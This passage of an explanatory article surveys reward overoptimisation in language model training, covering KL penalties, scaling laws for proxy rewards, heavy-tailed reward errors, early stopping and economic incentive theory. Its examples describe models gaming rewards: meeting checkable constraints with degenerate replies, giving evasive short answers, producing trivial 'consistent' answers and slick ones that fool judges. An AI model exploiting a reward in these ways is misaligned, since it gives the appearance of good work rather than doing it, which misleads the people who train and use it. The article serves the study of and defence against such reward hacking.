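| 64 | 3.17 | 0.40 |

Best-of-n is a mild form of optimisation. With β = 0.04, a value from published training runs, the linear-normal optimum would have a divergence of about 312, which best-of-n could not reach with any feasible number of samples.

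Finally, a developer can leave a quality out of the reward even if raters could judge it. Economic theory gives a condition under which this makes sense.

### The best weight on a measured quality

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI benchmarks. A benchmark designer publishes a weighted total of several test scores, and an AI lab decides what to improve in response. The vector $w$ lists what each score is worth to society, and $v$ lists the weights in the published total. The matrix $M$ describes how easily the lab can raise the scores. An off-diagonal entry is positive when work that raises one score also tends to raise another. As in the teacher's problem, $r$ measures dislike of risk, in this case the lab's. Σ here is the covariance of the noise in the scores.

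The lab's best response raises the scores by $Mv$ on average, at a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top M v$. The designer therefore maximises

$$w^\top M v - \tfrac{1}{2} v^\top M v - \tfrac{r}{2} v^\top \Sigma v,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights:

$$v = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w.$$

Without noise, $v$ equals $w$, so each score should count for exactly what it is worth. Now suppose there are two scores with independent noise, and the second gets steadily noisier until it measures nothing. Its weight shrinks to zero, and the weight on the first becomes

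$$v_1 = \frac{w_1 + w_2\,M_{12}/M_{11}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2/M_{11}}.$$

This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the teacher's bonus in different notation, because $M_{12}/M_{11}$ equals $-C_{12}/C_{22}$ when each kind of effort raises one score. With the teacher's original costs, equal values for the two tasks and no noise in the first score, the best weights are:

| Noise in the second score ($r\sigma_2^2$) | Weight on the first | Weight on the second |
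|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 |

The first score is perfectly accurate throughout, yet its weight halves because the second becomes harder to measure.

Haupt and colleagues estimated rough stand-ins for value, ease of improvement and noise on a standard set of test questions. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half of the questions, reinforcement learning on a third, and pretraining on only 14%. They infer that counting every question equally would steer labs towards whatever fine-tuning can improve. They did not estimate the full matrices, so these estimates don't test the formula.

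For a language model, $M_{12}/M_{11}$ is the slope that best predicts accuracy from polish in the reference model's answers. If the slope is −0.3, as in the earlier example, and there is no noise, the formula gives polish a weight of 0.4 instead of 1 when accuracy is worth twice as much as polish. When accuracy is worth five times as much, the weight is −0.5, so a developer who doesn't want to punish polish should leave it unrewarded.

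### The case against weakening everything

These weights depend on treating the KL penalty as a real cost. A teacher's exhaustion is one, and the surplus in the economic model counts it. A language model that has moved far from its reference model hasn't suffered anything, and its users care only about the answers. Without that cost, the case for a moderate reward disappears in the linear-normal model. Weakening the reward reduces the gain in polish and the loss of accuracy in the same proportion, so if training helps at one strength, it helps at every strength. The table shows the change in total value when only polish earns a reward and its correlation with accuracy is −0.3:

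| β | Accuracy worth twice as much as polish | Accuracy worth five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| 1 | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.80 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | +1.60 | −2.00 |

In the first column, the developer should train as hard as possible, and in the second, they shouldn't reward polish at all. Raising β never makes a harmful reward helpful.

A moderate reward strength can be best if each further gain in the measured quality is worth less than the last. Suppose accuracy is worth twice as much as the first bit of polish, and a rise of $p$ in polish is worth $p - p^2/8$. With $t$ = 1/β, the net gain is $0.4t - t^2/8$, which peaks at β = 0.63 and becomes a loss below β = 0.31.

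The other possibility is that among unusual answers, such as the slick ones, a higher reward no longer indicates a more valuable answer. Researchers study this case in experiments on overoptimisation.

### How far a reward model stays reliable

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

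Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score closely followed these curves, with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 samples. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

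A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. But it raised the smaller reward model's score at that distance, which made the results look better than they were. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

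The design is seriously limited for studying unmeasured qualities, because the gold model misses some qualities too. In one example, the best of 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets in water, and it scored 0.55. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can detect when a reward model imitates its raters badly, but not damage that the raters themselves would miss.

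Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}},$$

where $K$ is the limit on KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A lower limit gives up improvement that the data could support, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would only double the best limit, from about 6.4 to 12.6, and raise the attainable improvement by about 40%.

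They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score with noiseless labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. The tests selected or reweighted answers the reference model had already written, rather than training a language model on the reward. Like any test scored by a gold model, they also miss qualities that the gold model doesn't measure.

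### The cost of stopping early

Stopping early can prevent a decline, but it can also give up a lot of improvement. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They gave the agent an imperfect reward and increased the optimisation step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, and in the rest there was no such decline for early stopping to prevent.

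In their geometric explanation, training first moves the agent's behaviour in a direction that raises both rewards. Eventually the behaviour reaches a limit of what is possible, such as doing one thing all the time. Further training has to move along that limit, which still raises the imperfect reward but may lower the true one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example website has a similar limit, since it can't raise all four attributes at once.

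Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer supplies θ, an upper bound on the angle between the true reward and the imperfect one used in training, which measures how much they disagree. Training stops once the imperfect reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. Past that point, at least one true reward consistent with θ would start to fall.

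The rule prevented a decline in every simulated case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The loss is this large because the rule guards against the worst possible true reward, while most other possible true rewards would have kept rising. If the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential. For chatbots, estimating θ would require some of the slow accuracy checks that the developer hoped to avoid.

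### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

Raising β also has a theoretical weakness, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identified. The paper models the reward as true value plus an error and examines how often the error is enormous. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of enormous values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$. If a model gives answers with errors above 1,000 once in every 100 replies, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 replies, the average reward rises by at least as much, and the divergence falls to 0.0024. By choosing ever rarer and more extreme answers, a model could gain unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence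 and almost no change in true value. Increasing β to any finite value does not prevent this, but capping the reward does.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the reward gets stronger (as β approaches zero). Under these conditions, there would be no reason to weaken the reward.

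Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. For one of them, they also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best sequence they found scored only about 2 points above average and was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of more than 13. A stronger search might find worse cases. Light tails alone also can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value aren't independent, so that answers with large positive errors also tend to be worse. Capping the reward also has a drawback when a few outcomes matter enormously, as in stock trading, because it trains the model to ignore how large they are.

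Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose changing the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1$, so it rises much faster than KL divergence when a model favours rare answers. If training turns a one-in-a-million answer into the only answer, the KL divergence is about 14, while the chi-squared divergence is about a million. They penalise its square root, which in that case is 1,000, and the theory suggests a penalty strength of

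$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, and ρ is the correlation between reward and true value. λ is 0.44σ when the correlation is 0.9 and rises to 0.95σ when it is 0.3, which matches the economic advice to pay less for a poorer measure. If the trained model's reward, after subtracting the penalty, is higher than the reference model's, true value must have risen too. This guarantee holds only if ρ is correct, and a developer can estimate ρ only by measuring true value on a sample of answers.

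Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model, again with a larger reward model standing in for true value. They tried many strengths and reported the best for each penalty:

| Penalty | True reward (median of five runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 16.37 | none |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |

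Training without a penalty led to a large loss, while training with either a KL or a chi-squared penalty led to a modest gain. The chi-squared penalty did better than KL, but the difference was smaller than the spread among the KL runs.

A different result from Laidlaw and colleagues matters more for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a program learned to give slightly less insulin at each step because the reward favoured low costs. Each decision was close to the original program's, so a penalty on changes to individual decisions was very small, but over time glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the decisions led to worked much better.

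### What happens to accuracy and usefulness

All these experiments used simulated raters or simulated worlds. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show what happens to unrewarded qualities when language models train on real tasks, in some cases with different values of β.

The clearest case of crowding out comes from prompts with constraints that software can check. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and AI judges scored the reply 2.00 out of 10. The same request without the constraint scored 9.33. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained small models in five settings with rewards for meeting such constraints. The averages were:

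| | Constraints met, out of 100 | Quality of the answer, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only, β = 0.001 | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Same reward, adjusted for how well the answer fits the request | 34.64 | 4.59 |

On prompts where a model failed the constraints before training but met them afterwards, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points when the reward covered only the constraints, and by 0.28 points with the adjusted reward.

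Yoon and colleagues' adjusted reward adds a rough measure of the missing quality, with almost no extra computation. It uses the reference model to estimate how likely an answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. An answer earns a bonus if it meets at least some constraints and is at least as likely as the reference model's own constrained answer. It earns no bonus if it is more likely than the reference model's unconstrained answer, because rewarding likelihood without a limit had produced repetitive text.

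*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a model a pass-or-fail reward for factual accuracy, checked against retrieved sources, and did not reward usefulness. With β = 0.001, the model avoided errors by writing short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 kept the answers both accurate and informative.

A third case is models that look up documents and are rewarded for answering rephrased questions consistently. The easiest way to be consistent is to give the same trivial or wrong answer every time. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) recommends β = 0.05 as a starting point when no correct answers are available, and β = 0 when the reward can include accuracy, since measuring accuracy directly makes the weaker incentive unnecessary. The consistency reward keeps rising as β falls, so the developer should choose β by testing accuracy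 on separate questions.

A low limit on KL divergence can also change which features a model learns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and similar methods relied more on simple features such as length when the limit was low. The linear-normal model predicts no such change, but the finding is compatible with Singhal and colleagues' mixed results from a stronger KL penalty.

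Because a KL penalty slows learning, some developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead a penalty proportional to the squared gradient of the reward. This steers training towards behaviour whose reward stays stable when the model changes slightly. If a tiny change to the model would change its reward sharply, the reward may depend on a quirk of the judge, such as favouring particular formatting. In one test, a small model learned school mathematics from an AI judge that had the correct answers. The model's true accuracy kept improving with the penalty, but without it accuracy collapsed just as the gradient grew. The method can't help when a judge is consistently wrong, for example by favouring confident answers.

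### Other remedies from economics

As an alternative to weak incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers. A developer could train one model to gather facts and another to write them up, and reward only the writing model for polish. But the writing model would still select which facts to keep and how confidently to state them. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) point out in *Misaligned Agents* that a job consisting of a single decision cannot be split, and choosing the final wording of an answer is close to a single decision.

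Another remedy comes from Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, in which a potential offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Rare checks can therefore deter as well as frequent ones if the penalty is larger. Suppose a false but persuasive answer earns one point more than a true one. If experts thoroughly check one answer in 20, a penalty of 20 points for each false answer they find cancels the advantage on average, and a penalty of 40 makes the true answer better by a point. Because the checks are unpredictable, training discourages all false answers.

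Checking only one answer in 20 saves a lot of work. At the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters, a 20-sentence answer takes more than four hours to check, so the average falls to about 12 minutes per answer. For 100,000 training answers, that is still about 20,000 hours. Rare, large penalties also make the reward noisier, so training needs more answers to detect the pattern. Penalties don't help with errors that the experts miss.

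The third remedy is to hire someone who already cares about the unmeasured task. In *Misaligned Agents*, a manager divides a resource between two activities. Let $a$ be the share that goes to the first and α the share the manager would choose without a bonus. The manager earns $b_1$ and $b_2$ per unit of measured performance on the two activities, and bears a private cost of $\tfrac{c}{2}(a-\alpha)^2$ for departing from α. If a unit of the resource adds $p_1$ or $p_2$ to measured performance, the manager chooses

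$$a = \alpha + \frac{b_1 p_1 - b_2 p_2}{c}.$$

A large bonus on the well-measured activity raises $a$, and a manager with a lower α offsets the increase. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) conclude that a firm whose social impact is hard to measure may do best with a chief executive who cares more about impact than its owners do. The firm can then pay generously for profit. An executive who shares the owners' preferences is better when both activities can be measured without error, or when the executive knows nothing that the owners don't.

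In language model training, the reference model corresponds to α and the KL penalty to the private cost. The equivalent remedy is to train the reference model for accuracy before rewarding anything else. In the linear-normal case with a correlation of −0.3 and β = 1, rewarding polish lowers accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations. If earlier training has raised accuracy by the same amount without changing the correlation, the final model is as accurate as the original and one standard deviation more polished. The starting point also mattered in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where most of the loss of accuracy in biographies occurred before preference training.

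An accurate reference model still doesn't make strong optimisation safe. Suppose earlier training replaces most slick answers with polished ones, cutting the slick share from 1% to 0.1%. With β = 0.25, accuracy after preference training is then 74% instead of 50%, but with β = 0.1, about 98% of the final model's answers are still slick.
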